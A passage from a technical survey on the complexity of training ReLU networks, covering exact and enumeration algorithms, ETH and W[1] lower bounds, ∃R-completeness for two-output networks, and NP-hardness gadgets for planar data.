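- E ≥ y_(s−1), and E ≥ −y for every negative label y.

The last condition is needed because the output is never negative, so it misses a negative label y by at least −y. If the program's minimum is y_s or more, the guess was too low; otherwise it was right or too high. A binary search that solves about log n linear programs finds the lowest guess that isn't too low, and the minimum of that guess's program is the answer.

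(The printed version leaves out the condition E ≥ y_(s−1). Without it, the program can report an error that is too small, because it ignores the samples on which the unit is inactive. The rest of the method works once the condition is added.)

For example, take the samples (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 10). With s = 1, the unit has to approximate both positive labels from both sides, and the minimum is 2.75. This is more than y₁ = 1, so the guess was too low. With s = 2, the unit does not have to fit the sample with label 1. The unit [10x − 10]+ fits the other two exactly, and the minimum is 1, which is below y₂ = 10. The smallest possible maximum error is therefore 1. Without the added condition, the minimum of the second program would have been 0.

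The method also works when each label is an interval, such as a measurement with a tolerance, and the goal is to minimise the largest distance between an output and its interval. With ordinary labels, a minimum of zero for s = 1 means an exact fit exists, so the algorithm includes the linear-programming test for realizable data as a special case.

### Enumeration for concave losses

The algorithm of Arora and colleagues applies when p ≥ 1, because the loss is convex. It does not apply when p < 1, because fixing the signs and the activation pattern no longer leaves a convex program. Froese and colleagues extend the enumeration to every loss that is a concave function of the absolute error |f(x) − y|.

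If a region bounded by hyperplanes has corners, a concave function that is bounded below on it reaches its minimum at one of them. The loss on one sample is concave on each side of an exact fit but not across it, since it falls to zero at the fit and rises on both sides. The algorithm therefore divides the possible weights further, according to whether each output is above or below its label. The total loss is concave within each of these regions, so the best weights lie at a corner of some region.

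A network of k units has k(d + 1) weights and biases, so k(d + 1) independent equations determine a corner. The candidates are the kn equations that put a sample on a unit's boundary and the n equations that make the network fit a sample exactly. Trying every selection takes time (nk)^O(dk), and the whole algorithm takes

2ᵏ · (nk)^O(dk) · poly(n, d, k).

This is slower than the convex case, but still polynomial for fixed d and k.

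If the samples don't all lie in a lower-dimensional flat subspace, some best unit lies at a corner, where it satisfies d + 1 independent equations that each either put a sample on the boundary or fit it exactly. With the three samples (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1) and p = ½, two equations determine the unit. Fitting the first and last samples exactly gives the constant 1, which misses the middle one by 1, for a total loss of 1. No other corner has a lower loss. Because the loss is concave, spreading the error among all three samples can increase the total. The constant ⅔, which minimises the squared error, has a total loss of about 1.97.

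### Whether the exponent can be smaller

For every finite p, the enumeration algorithms train one ReLU in time n^O(d), and the theorem rules out time n^o(d) under ETH. Froese and colleagues concluded that searching through the partitions is essentially the best possible method. Brand and colleagues likewise call their enumeration algorithm essentially optimal for a single unit because it matches this lower bound.

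The lower bound comes from two reductions, from 3-SAT to multicolored clique and from there to training. The first reduction divides a formula's M clauses into q groups, one for each color. The vertices of a color are the truth assignments to its group's variables that satisfy all the group's clauses, and two vertices of different colors are adjacent if their assignments agree on every variable they share. A multicolored clique then gives a satisfying assignment for the whole formula. A group involves at most 3M/q variables, so the graph has N ≤ q · 2^(3M/q) vertices. If q grows slowly enough with M, an algorithm for clique that takes time f(q) · N^o(q) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^o(M). Lokshtanov and colleagues explain that ETH rules this out, even though ETH is stated in terms of the number of variables rather than clauses.

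The refutation of ETH breaks the first step of this argument, but it doesn't provide a faster algorithm for clique. The natural way to write clique as a formula uses at least one variable for each of the N vertices, so the new satisfiability algorithm would take time 2^o(N), which is much slower than N^q when q is small.

The W[1]-hardness result does not depend on ETH. ETH implies that FPT and W[1] are different, but the converse is not known to hold, so they may differ even if ETH is false. If they do, no algorithm can train one ReLU in time f(d) · poly(n).

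The second link does not depend on ETH. Because d = 2q and n is polynomial in N, any algorithm that trains one ReLU in time f(d) · n^o(d) also solves multicolored clique in time f(2q) · N^o(q). Enumerating partitions is therefore essentially optimal in its dependence on d unless clique has a much faster algorithm than exhaustive search. Fomin and colleagues describe a common belief that no such algorithm exists, although ETH was part of the reason for that belief. Manurangsi's weaker hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes longer than 2^(N^c) for every c < 1, would still rule out training in time n^(d^c) for every c < 1. The argument is the same, with q proportional to the square root of the number of variables.

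All these bounds are for finding the exact minimum. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and an additive error of ε is acceptable, the grid search described earlier takes time (1/ε)^O(d) · poly(n), so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d for any fixed ε. Froese and colleagues left open whether an algorithm with a similar running time could come within a reasonable factor of the smallest error.

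## 2021 to 2022: Networks with several outputs and complexity beyond NP

Every network discussed so far has had a single output, apart from one special case that Bakshi and colleagues studied. The training problem is both NP-hard and in NP when the network has one linear output, but it almost certainly lies outside NP when there are two outputs.

### One output

The short certificate for an exact fit also works for any target error θ. It consists of the signs of the output coefficients, which take k bits, and the activation pattern, which takes nk bits. Once these are fixed, finding the smallest squared error is a convex quadratic program. If the data are rational, the minimum is also rational and has polynomially many digits, because linear equations determine it. An algorithm can therefore compute it exactly and compare it with θ. The exact algorithm of Arora and colleagues works in essentially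 the same way, except that it searches for the signs and pattern instead of receiving them in a certificate.

The argument relies on moving the size of each output coefficient inside its unit, which leaves only a sign. With two outputs, the network computes

f₁(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ [wⱼ·x + bⱼ]+ and f₂(x) = Σⱼ c′ⱼ [wⱼ·x + bⱼ]+.

Both outputs use the same hidden units with different coefficients. If we move |cⱼ| inside unit j, the unit's coefficient in the second output becomes c′ⱼ/|cⱼ|, which can be any real number. Wherever the unit is active, the second output contains the product of this unknown number and the unit's unknown weights. Fixing the activation pattern removes the rectifiers but not these products, so the remaining problem is no longer a convex program. Giving the second output its own copy of the weights would make the equations linear, but each unit's copy would have to be a multiple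 of the original, which is also a non-convex condition.

### Polynomial equations and the class ∃R

The natural class for such problems is ∃R, which takes its name from the existential theory of the reals. Its defining problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. A problem is in ∃R if it reduces to this one, and it is ∃R-complete if the reverse reduction exists too. For example, consider the system

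X · Y = 1 and Y + Y = X.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 2Y² = 1, so Y is 1/√2 or −1/√2, and X is √2 or −√2. The system has real solutions but no rational ones.

Nobody knows short, easily verified evidence that works for every system. Irrational numbers are not an obstacle in themselves, because "the positive root of X² = 2" is a short description. But even whole-number solutions can be too long to write down. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) illustrate this with repeated squaring in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*. If x₀ = 2 and each later unknown is the square of the one before, twenty short equations force x₂₀ to have more than a million binary digits.

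Every problem in NP is also in ∃R, because the equation x(x − 1) = 0 restricts an unknown to 0 or 1, and polynomials can then express the clauses of a formula. Canny proved in 1988 that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to solve any problem in ∃R. Most researchers believe that ∃R is larger than NP, but Schaefer and colleagues note that nobody has proved this. *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025) still calls the exact complexity of ∃R's defining problem wide open.

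Training a ReLU network is in ∃R for any number of outputs. The weights are the unknowns, and the polynomial conditions u ≥ 0, u ≥ z and u(u − z) = 0 express u = [z]+.

### Networks with specially designed connections

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) gave the first proof that training is ∃ℝ-complete, in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*. Their networks have one hidden layer, three outputs and some connections missing, and the training instance specifies which units are connected. The units have no rectifier and output a weighted sum.

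The reduction starts from ETR-INV, a restricted form of the defining problem that is still ∃R-complete. Every constraint in ETR-INV is either X + Y = Z or X · Y = 1, as in the example above. To encode X · Y = 1, Abrahamsen and colleagues use an input with only one path to some output, through two connections with weights X and Y. A sample with 1 at that input, 0 at every other input and label 1 forces the product of the weights to be 1. Other samples force sums of weights to be zero.

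The hardness result depends on the missing connections. If every hidden unit were connected to every input and output, three or more hidden units without rectifiers could produce any linear function from the inputs to the three outputs, and training would be ordinary least squares. Abrahamsen and colleagues only sketched how their proof might extend to ReLUs, and they conjectured that training fully connected ReLU networks is also ∃R-complete.

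### A ridge made of four ReLUs

In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022, presented at NeurIPS 2023), Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete for networks with two inputs and two outputs, even when the target error is zero and the data contain only 13 different labels. The reduction again starts from ETR-INV, but it encodes the variables in the shape of the network's function instead of in individual weights, because many different choices of weights give the same function.

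The building block is a ridge-shaped function that Froese and Hertrich call a levee. In its simplest form it is

[z + 2]+ − [z + 1]+ − [z − 1]+ + [z − 2]+, where z = x₂ − m·x₁.

This function is 0 up to z = −2, rises to 1 at z = −1, stays there until z = 1 and falls back to 0 at z = 2. Over the plane, it forms a ridge along the line x₂ = m·x₁. Bertschinger and colleagues store a real number in the steepness of one side of the ridge. Froese and Hertrich later used the direction m of such ridges to encode discrete choices.

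Their levee is 6 high. If t is the position across the ridge and s is the steepness of the rising side, the levee is

s[t − 4 + 3/s]+ − s[t − 4 − 3/s]+ − [t − 8]+ + [t − 14]+.

The samples require these heights:

| Position t | 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 6, 7, 8 | 10 | 12 | 14, 15, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

They determine everything except s. The rising side must pass through height 3 at t = 4, but its slope s can be any value of at least 3/2. At s = 3/2 it rises from t = 2 to t = 6, and a steeper side starts later and ends sooner. One more sample keeps s at or below 3. The levee then represents X = s − 1, which lies between ½ and 2. This range is enough because the reduction can start from ETR-INV instances that have either a solution within it or no solution at all.

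Each ReLU can bend the function along only one line. The function must bend between three neighboring samples whenever their labels do not lie on a straight line, and this happens in four separate places. The reduction allows exactly as many hidden units as its gadgets need in total, so no unit is left over to fit the samples in some other way. To extend the levee across the plane, the reduction replaces each position t with a line parallel to the ridge and places three samples on it.

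### Addition where ridges cross

Where levees cross, their heights add up. At a distance of 1 uphill from the line t = 4, a levee has height 3 + s, which is 4 + X. At the same distance downhill, it has height 3 − s, which is 2 − X. To enforce X + Y = Z, Bertschinger and colleagues place a sample where the uphill lines for X and Y meet the downhill line for Z. The network's output there is

(4 + X) + (4 + Y) + (2 − Z),

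so the label 10 forces X + Y = Z.

Three given lines rarely meet at one point, so the construction first copies each value onto a new levee that it can place freely. It makes the two values equal by adding a sample with label 6 where the uphill line of the old levee meets the downhill line of the new one.

Addition and copying work with one output. The constraint X · Y = 1 requires the second.

### A product from two outputs

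For this constraint, the samples ask for a different levee in each output:

| Position t | 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 7 | 9, 10, 11 | 13 | 15 | 17, 18, 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First label | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second label | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Each levee bends four times, but the two outputs have only five hidden units between them, so they have to share three of the bends. A hidden unit's weights and bias determine where its bend is, so the position is the same in both outputs. A unit leaves an output unaffected only if its coefficient there is zero.

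Two of the shared bends belong to the falling sides. The third lies at some position p between 4 and 7, where the first levee reaches its top and the second begins to rise. Let s and s′ be the steepness of the two rising sides. The first levee climbs from 3 to 6 between t = 4 and t = p, and the second climbs from 0 to 3 between t = p and t = 7, so

s(p − 4) = 3 and s′(7 − p) = 3.

The two distances add up to 3, so 3/s + 3/s′ = 3. Substituting s = X + 1 and s′ = Y + 1 gives X · Y = 1.

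These equations contain the products that made the one-output argument fail. With only the first output, the unit that bends at p would contribute −[st − sp]+, and we could treat its weight s and bias −sp as two separate unknowns in linear equations. With two outputs, the unit has coefficient −s in the first and s′ in the second, and we can move the magnitude of only one of them inside the brackets.

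Samples where the levee crosses other levees copy X into the first output and Y into the second. Each of these samples should constrain only one output, so three extra units form a V-shaped trench that can lower the other output there by any amount of 2 or more. With a suitable label, the sample then requires only that the levees' combined height in that other output be at least some value, a condition that always holds.

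For the system X · Y = 1 and Y + Y = X, the construction produces 323 samples and allows 37 hidden units. An exact fit requires X = √2, so the shared bend must be at p = 1 + 3√2, or about 5.24. At the sample for the addition, the three levees have heights of about 4.71, 4.71 and 0.59, which sum to 10. All the samples have rational coordinates and labels, but no network with rational weights fits them all exactly. Rational weights close enough to the exact solution can make the error arbitrarily small, but not zero.

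Bertschinger and colleagues prove a general version of this. For every real root α of a polynomial with integer coefficients, some data set has an exact fit with weights built from α and rational numbers by ordinary arithmetic, but none with weights from a number system that lacks α.

Whenever the hard data can be fitted exactly, they can be fitted by a function whose outputs change by at most 25 times the distance between two inputs, so the hardness does not depend on extremely steep functions. The labels must vary in more than one direction, however. If they all lie on one line through the origin, projecting the outputs onto that line never increases the squared error, and the problem reduces to one output. Bertschinger and colleagues left open how hard training is with one input and several outputs.

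### What ∃R-completeness means for solvers

For networks with one output, the algorithm of Arora and colleagues solves one polynomial-time program for each activation pattern. Unless NP equals ∃R, this approach cannot work with two outputs, however many patterns it tries. If it did, the right pattern would be short evidence for a yes answer, which would put the problem in NP. If the two classes differ, there is also no efficient general way to translate the problem for a satisfiability or integer-programming solver, the usual tools for large NP-complete problems.

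General methods for polynomial systems can decide whether an exact fit exists. Their running time is polynomial when the number of unknowns is fixed, but at least exponential in that number, so they are infeasible for large networks. Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2020) gave more specialised algorithms for networks with several outputs in *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs*. An exact solver also has to represent irrational weights symbolically, since rounding them to any number of digits can make an exact fit inexact.

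Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that ∃R-completeness helps explain why people train networks by gradient descent instead of using solvers for NP-complete problems. This is probably not the main explanation, because people also use gradient descent for networks with one output, for which the problem is in NP. ∃R-completeness also doesn't prevent good results in practice. *Oracle Separations for RPH* (2025) gives neural network training as an example of an ∃R-complete problem that people solve well enough on a huge scale.

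The step beyond NP also depends on allowing weights of unlimited precision. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) require the weights to be rational numbers with at most polynomially many bits. The weights then serve as short evidence for a yes answer, and they prove that training ReLU networks is NP-complete in this setting, even for deep networks. The restriction can also change the answer, since real weights can fit the 323 samples above with zero error but rational weights cannot. Bertschinger and colleagues expected that rounding the weights might also place approximate training in NP, but they knew of no proof.

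## 2023: Two-dimensional data and networks of four ReLUs

Bertschinger and colleagues proved that training is hard on data in the plane, but only for networks with two outputs. For networks with one output, every known reduction produced data whose dimension grows with the size of the combinatorial problem, so training on planar data might still have been easy. With d = 2, the exact algorithm of Arora and colleagues solves about n^(2k) convex programs, which is exponential in the number of units k.

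Arora and colleagues had asked for a running time that, for fixed dimension d, is polynomial in the number of samples n "and/or" the number of units k. Froese and Hertrich treat the two readings as separate questions. Under the stricter reading, the running time must be (nk)^f(d) for some function f, so k cannot appear in an exponent. Under the looser one, n^f(d) · g(k, d) is enough, and g may grow exponentially with k. In 2023 they proved that no algorithm meets the stricter condition unless P = NP, because deciding whether k ReLUs can fit two-dimensional data exactly is NP-hard when k is part of the input. Adding coordinates that are always zero extends this result to every higher fixed dimension.

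### Clauses with exactly one true variable

The reduction starts from positive one-in-three 3-SAT. Each clause is a set of three variables without negations, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment makes exactly one variable true in every clause. For example, a single clause has three such assignments, but the four possible clauses on four variables have none. Each variable appears in three of those clauses, so the total number of true entries is a multiple of 3, whereas one true entry per clause would make it 4.

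Froese and Hertrich represent each choice from a finite list by the slope of a levee's center line. They use the simplest form of levee, which has height 1 up to a vertical distance of 1 from the center line, height 0 from a distance of 2 onward, and sides of fixed steepness.

### A gadget that allows only certain slopes

The main building block is the selection gadget. For any list of slopes s₁ < … < s_ℓ, it is a set of 29 + 2ℓ samples that four ReLUs can fit exactly only by forming a levee whose slope is on the list. With the two slopes −1 and 1, the gadget has these 33 samples:

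| Value of x₁ | x₂ for label 0 | x₂ for label ⅓ | x₂ for label ⅔ | x₂ for label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2, ±3, ±4 | ±5/3 | ±4/3 | −1, 0, 1 |
| −⅓ and ⅓ | ±7/3, ±10/3, ±13/3 | – | – | −⅔, 0, ⅔ |
| −2 and 2 | 0 | – | – | – |

Both levees fit all the samples. For example, the sample (⅓, 7/3) lies exactly 2 above the center line of the levee with slope 1, and at that distance the levee's height has just reached 0.

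To see that nothing else fits, note that each ReLU bends the function along one line, upward if its coefficient is +1 and downward if it is −1. Four ReLUs therefore give at most four such lines. The proof determines them step by step:

1. On each of the vertical lines x₁ = −⅓, 0 and ⅓, the labels start with three zeros, reach three ones and end with three zeros. The function has to bend upward, downward, downward and upward again. This uses all four lines, so the function is 0 on the outside, 1 in the middle and straight on the two sides in between.
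2. On x₁ = 0, the labels ⅓ and ⅔ fix the two sides exactly, so the four lines pass through x₂ = −2, −1, 1 and 2.
3. The two lines of the lower side stay on the lower side. If the line through (0, −1) belonged to the upper side at x₁ = −⅓, it would be at a height of at least ⅔ there. It would then be at −8/3 or lower at x₁ = ⅓, where the function has no bends.
4. Between the two lines of one side, the function is linear, so it rises from 0 to 1 over the same vertical distance on every vertical line. The two lines are therefore parallel.

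The function is now a ridge whose lower side has some slope s and whose upper side has some slope t. The samples at x₁ = ±⅓ keep both slopes between −1 and 1. The last two samples, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), have label 0 and force the slopes to be both −1 or both 1, as intended. Suppose first that s ≤ t. If s < 1, the ridge's lower edge at x₁ = 2 is at 2s − 2, which is below the sample (2, 0). The upper edge cannot be above that sample, so 2t + 2 ≤ 0 and t ≤ −1, which makes both slopes −1. If s = 1, both slopes are 1. If s were greater than t, the ridge would widen to the left, and the sample (−2, 0) rules this out in the same way. For example, a levee with slope 0.9 fits every sample near the vertical axis that lies outside its sloping sides, but it has height 0.2 at (2, 0).

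For a longer list, the gadget has two samples with label 0 for each pair of neighboring slopes, at a horizontal distance of 4/(sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) to the left and right of the center. Each sample lies where the strips covered by the levees with those two slopes just touch, and a levee with an intermediate slope would cover it. The gadget needs four ReLUs regardless of the number of slopes.

### Stacking the gadgets

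For a formula with N variables and M clauses, the reduction uses N + M gadgets, all centered on the vertical axis. Each variable has a gadget with two possible slopes, −1 for true and 1 for false. Each clause has a gadget with three possible slopes, one for each variable in the clause, and the chosen slope identifies the variable that is supposed to be true.

The gadgets' centers are at least Δ = 16M + 6 apart. Clause j has its center at height jΔ and variable i at height −iΔ. The three slopes for clause j are

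−1 + (2j − 2)/(2M), −1 + (2j − 1)/(2M) and −1 + 2j/(2M),

which all lie between −1 and 0. Since higher clauses have slopes at least as large, the levees of different clauses stay at least Δ apart to the right of the axis.

The network has k = 4(M + N) units. Each gadget requires four bends at its own place on the vertical axis, so the gadgets use up every unit. Froese and Hertrich then work upward from the lowest gadget. Its four lines cannot belong to any other gadget, so they form a levee with one of its allowed slopes. Subtracting this levee leaves the same problem with one fewer gadget, because the distance Δ is large enough to keep every allowed levee at zero on the samples of all other gadgets.

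The networks that fit all the gadgets therefore compute exactly the 3^M · 2^N functions that are sums of one allowed levee per gadget. The argument would fail if the network had a spare unit, because that unit could correct the output at other samples.

### Samples that connect clauses to variables

So far, the choices are independent of one another. The reduction adds one sample with label 1 for each variable in each clause. This sample lies where the center line of the clause's levee for that variable crosses the center line of the levee that makes the variable false. No other allowed levee reaches this point. The crossing is at least Δ to the right of the axis, where the clause's three levees are more than 8 apart.

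The output at the sample is the number of these two levees that the network contains, which is 0, 1 or 2. The label is 1, so the network must contain exactly one of them. This means that the variable is true exactly when the clause selects it. Since each clause selects one variable, exactly one of its variables is true. Conversely, every assignment that makes exactly one variable true in each clause gives a choice of levees that fits all the samples.

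The data set has 38M + 33N samples, so it grows only linearly with the size of the formula. The coordinates are fractions with small numerators and denominators, so these hard instances, unlike those built from subset sum, need no numbers with many digits.

### One clause in the plane

For the single clause {v₁, v₂, v₃}, M = 1 and N = 3, so Δ = 22 and the network has 16 units. The clause's gadget has 35 samples, each of the three variable gadgets has 33, and there are three connecting samples, for a total of 137.

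The clause's gadget is centered at (0, 22) and allows the slopes −1, −½ and 0. At x₁ = 8, the corresponding levees cover the heights 12 to 16, 16 to 20 and 20 to 24. The gadget has samples with label 0 at (8, 16) and (8, 20), where these ranges meet, and at the mirrored points (−8, 28) and (−8, 24).

The variables have their centers at (0, −22), (0, −44) and (0, −66). The connecting samples are at these crossings:

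| Connecting sample | Center line of the clause's levee | Center line if the variable is false |
|---|---|---|
| (22, 0) | for v₁: x₂ = 22 − x₁ | v₁: x₂ = x₁ − 22 |
| (44, 0) | for v₂: x₂ = 22 − ½x₁ | v₂: x₂ = x₁ − 44 |
| (88, 22) | for v₃: x₂ = 22 | v₃: x₂ = x₁ − 66 |

Every other center line is a vertical distance of at least 11 from each of these samples, far beyond the distance of 2 at which a levee's height reaches zero. If a variable is true, its levee slopes downward to the right and stays well below all three samples.

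Three choices for the clause and two for each variable give 24 networks that fit the four gadgets. The next table shows some of them.

| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Variable the clause selects | Outputs at (22, 0), (44, 0), (88, 22) |
|---|---|---|
| true, false, false | v₁ | 1, 1, 1 |
| false, false, false | v₁ | 2, 1, 1 |
| true, true, false | v₁ | 1, 0, 1 |
| true, true, false | v₂ | 0, 1, 1 |

When two variables are true, the clause can account for only one of them, so the output is 0 at the other's sample. Only three of the 24 networks fit all 137 samples, one for each way of making exactly one variable true.

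### What the planar result covers

The hardness holds for any loss that is zero only when output and label agree. Because the target error is zero, approximating the minimum error within any factor is also NP-hard. With squared error, the problem remains NP-hard when the target error θ is positive. To show this, we can add one input twice, with labels a and −a, at a point where every allowed levee is zero. These two samples contribute at least 2a² to the error, and exactly 2a² when the network outputs 0 there, so the same reduction works with θ = 2a².

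Froese and Hertrich expect their reductions to extend to additive approximation if the problem is suitably defined, but they leave this open because the analysis would be much more technical. They also expect the reductions to extend with little difficulty to other piecewise linear units, such as leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs. Smooth units would probably need a different method because the gadgets depend on sharp bends.

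The hard networks are large relative to their data, with 4(M + N) units for 38M + 33N samples, or between eight and ten samples per unit. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude fast algorithms for planar data when the network has only a few units, which is the case in the looser reading of Arora and colleagues' question.

### Four ReLUs and zero error

The second theorem fixes the number of units and lets the dimension d vary. Froese and colleagues had shown by their reduction from clique that training one ReLU is W[1]-hard in d. That result needs a positive target error, because linear programming can be used to check whether one ReLU fits the data exactly. They had left open what happens with more units. Froese and Hertrich proved that training four ReLUs is W[1]-hard in d even when deciding only whether zero error is possible.

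The source problem is 2-hyperplane separability, which Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote had proved W[1]-hard in 2009. Given two finite point sets P and Q in d dimensions, the problem is to find two hyperplanes such that every line segment from a point of P to a point of Q crosses at least one of them. No point of P or Q may lie on either hyperplane.

If a hard instance has a solution, it has one in which all of P lies on the positive side of the first hyperplane and the negative side of the second. In that solution, every point of Q is either on the positive side of both hyperplanes or on the negative side of both. Both hyperplanes are also more than r = 1/m³ away from every point, where m is the total number of points.

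The training data contain every point of P with label 1 and every point of Q with label 0. For each pair of points p in P and q in Q, the data also contain two samples on the segment between them, one at distance r/2 from p with label 1 and one at distance r/2 from q with label 0. The number of samples is proportional to m², and the dimension is unchanged.

Suppose the hyperplanes exist, and let u and v be the signed distances of an input from the first and the second. With β = 4/r, the four ReLUs

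[βu]+ − [βu − 1]+ − [βv]+ + [βv − 1]+

form an upward step of height 1 at the first hyperplane and a downward step at the second. On P, u is positive and v is negative, so the output is 1. On Q, either both steps cancel or neither has begun, so the output is 0. Each step is complete within a distance of r/4, and the extra samples are at least r/2 from both hyperplanes, so the network fits them too. If the two hyperplanes are parallel, the function is a steep levee.

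Conversely, suppose four ReLUs fit the data. Along each segment from p to q, the labels are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the function must bend downward somewhere on the segment and upward somewhere else. Only a unit with coefficient −1 can produce the downward bend, and only one with coefficient +1 can produce the upward bend. The hyperplanes of the negative units therefore cross every segment, and so do those of the positive units. Among four units, at most two have the less common sign, and their hyperplanes solve the separation problem. (If one of them happens to pass through a point, a tiny shift moves it away without undoing any crossing.)

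The same counting argument works for five units, since three of each sign would require six. For larger fixed k, Froese and Hertrich note that one can add samples far from the others to use up the remaining units.

If ETH holds, the reduction also rules out any algorithm that runs in time f(d) · n^o(d), which would make the n^O(d) enumeration for four units essentially optimal. OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm of October 2026, which has a machine-checked proof, refutes ETH, so this bound is now unsupported. The W[1]-hardness does not rely on ETH.

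### The same results for threshold units

Froese and Hertrich adapt both constructions to networks that output a weighted sum of threshold units with values 0 and 1. In the plane, two threshold units can form a strip of height 1, which replaces a levee. Deciding whether zero error is possible is again NP-hard, now with k = 2(M + N). This answers a question Khalife and Basu asked in 2022.

One threshold unit can form a complete step, so training to zero error is already W[1]-hard in d with two units. The data are the points of P and Q, without the samples in between. The network's output is constant on each region between the hyperplanes, so it can fit the labels only if no region contains points of both sets. The clique reduction also works for a single threshold unit, with a positive target error.

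### When every coefficient is positive

An exact fit is easier to find if every coefficient must be +1. The network then computes a convex function, and Froese and Hertrich give an algorithm that decides in time

2^O(k²d) · poly(n, d, k)

whether an exact fit exists, where the polynomial also depends on the number of digits in the data. Neither k nor d appears in the exponent of n, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k and d together. For any constant dimension, this gives a positive answer to the looser question, but only in this special case.

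The algorithm uses the fact that each ReLU outputs the larger of 0 and a linear function. A sum of ReLUs with positive coefficients is therefore the maximum, over all sets I of units, of the sum of wⱼ·x + bⱼ for j in I. The maximum occurs when I contains exactly the active units, where a unit with wⱼ·x + bⱼ = 0 can count as active or inactive. Fitting the data exactly means assigning each sample a set I so that the values wⱼ·x + bⱼ for units in I are at least zero and add up to the label, and the values for all other units are at most zero. Once the sets are fixed, these conditions are linear in the weights and biases.

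Trying all 2ᵏ sets for each of n samples would take time 2^(nk). The algorithm avoids this by working out which assignments are already forced:

1. For every unassigned sample and every set I, solve a linear program that finds the smallest possible value of I's sum at that sample, given the conditions so far.
2. If this value is above the label, abandon the branch, because the network's output can never be lower than the sum for any set.
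3. If it equals the label, assign I to the sample and return to the first step. The output is at least I's sum, so an exact fit must make the two equal.
4. If neither case occurs, choose any unassigned sample and try all 2ᵏ sets for it in separate branches.

Once every sample has a set, one more linear program checks whether the conditions have a solution.

When the algorithm branches on a sample, for every set I, the sum over I can still be below the label, so requiring the sum to equal the label lowers the dimension of the set of possible weights by at least one. The network has k(d + 1) weights and biases, so after at most k(d + 1) + 1 such steps no possible weights remain. The number of branches is therefore at most about 2^(k(k(d+1)+1)), however many samples there are.

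For example, two units with coefficient +1 can fit the V-shaped data (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1). For the empty set, the sum is always 0, which equals the label at x = 1, so both units must be inactive there. The algorithm then branches on the sample at x = 0. If only the first unit is active, then b₁ = 1 and w₁ ≤ −1, so the first unit is inactive at x = 2. The second unit must fit that sample, and the final linear program finds weights such as those in [1 − x]+ + [x − 1]+. There are at most 4 · 4 = 16 combinations to test, because the sample at x = 1 needed no branching.

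The bound grows too quickly for the method to be practical, and Froese and Hertrich do not expect it to be. With five units and ten inputs, the bound is 2²⁸⁰, or about 2 × 10⁸⁴. The earlier coloring data also have only positive coefficients, and detecting an exact fit for them is NP-hard even with two units. This hardness is consistent with the algorithm because the dimension of those data grows with the number of vertices.

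This kind of result requires both restrictions. If the target error may be positive, training is W[1]-hard in d even for a single unit. If negative coefficients are allowed, the sum for a set of units is no longer a lower bound on the output, so the algorithm cannot detect forced assignments. The theorem for four ReLUs rules out any fixed-parameter algorithm for that case unless FPT = W[1].

### The cases left open

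Two questions remained about exact training:

- For data in the plane, is training fixed-parameter tractable in the number of units k?
- For two or three ReLUs, is detecting an exact fit fixed-parameter tractable in the dimension d?

The first is also open for threshold units. A proof of W[1]-hardness in k for any constant dimension would give a negative answer to the looser question from Arora and colleagues. The planar reduction doesn't prove this, because k grows with the formula. A selection gadget can offer many slopes with only four units, which might help with a reduction from clique, but the samples also have to exclude forbidden pairs of choices. A sample where two levees cross fixes the exact number of levees present, so it can't rule out having both while still allowing either one or neither.

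A related problem suggests that the answer may be negative. In *On the Parameterized Complexity of Red-Blue Points Separation*, Bonnet, Giannopoulos and Lampis (2017) studied how to separate red from blue points in the plane with as few lines as possible. They gave evidence that no algorithm is much faster than trying all n^O(k) choices of k lines. Their hardness proof also selects lines from many slopes. The result does not transfer directly to training, because a network must produce the right labels as a sum of k units, which is a stronger requirement than separating the points with k lines.

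The construction above does not answer the second question, because it needs two ReLUs for each step, and two or three in total are too few. The W[1]-hardness result for Boob and colleagues' network does not settle the case k = 2 either, because that network's output unit is also a ReLU.

Neither question appears to have an answer as of December 2026. Brand and colleagues cite the planar result in the July 2026 version of their paper, but their algorithms are for networks of constant size. In *Tractability via Low Dimensionality*, Ganian and colleagues (2026) showed that training quantized networks, whose weights come from a finite set, is fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension, width and number of outputs combined. Their result does not cover ordinary real weights. The mathematics that OpenAI's internal model produced in October doesn't seem to include an answer either. Fortnow's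 catalogue of it, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles is about training neural networks.

### Minimising the number of neurons

A result from October 2026 sounds similar but concerns a different problem. In *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Lee (2026) starts from a given ReLU network instead of a list of samples. The problem is to find the smallest number of hidden neurons with which a network with two hidden layers can approximate the given one, keeping the error, an integral over the whole input space, below a given tolerance. Lee proves that computing this number is NP-hard for every fixed input dimension, including d = 1.

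The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a deep target network whose first input encodes truth values in its binary digits. With three variables, the input 11/16, or 0.1011 in binary, represents the assignment true, false, true. The final 1 keeps the input away from the boundary with neighboring assignments. The network reads the digits one at a time, doubling the remainder each time, and then checks the clauses. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the output is 1 on a short interval around that input. If no assignment does, the output is zero wherever the digits encode an assignment. Lee adds a very small bump elsewhere so that the target is nonzero somewhere even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

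If the formula is unsatisfiable, the constant function 0 is within the tolerance, so the network needs no neurons. If the formula is satisfiable, 0 is too far from the target, so the network needs at least d + 2 hidden neurons, because any other function with a finite integral requires at least that many.

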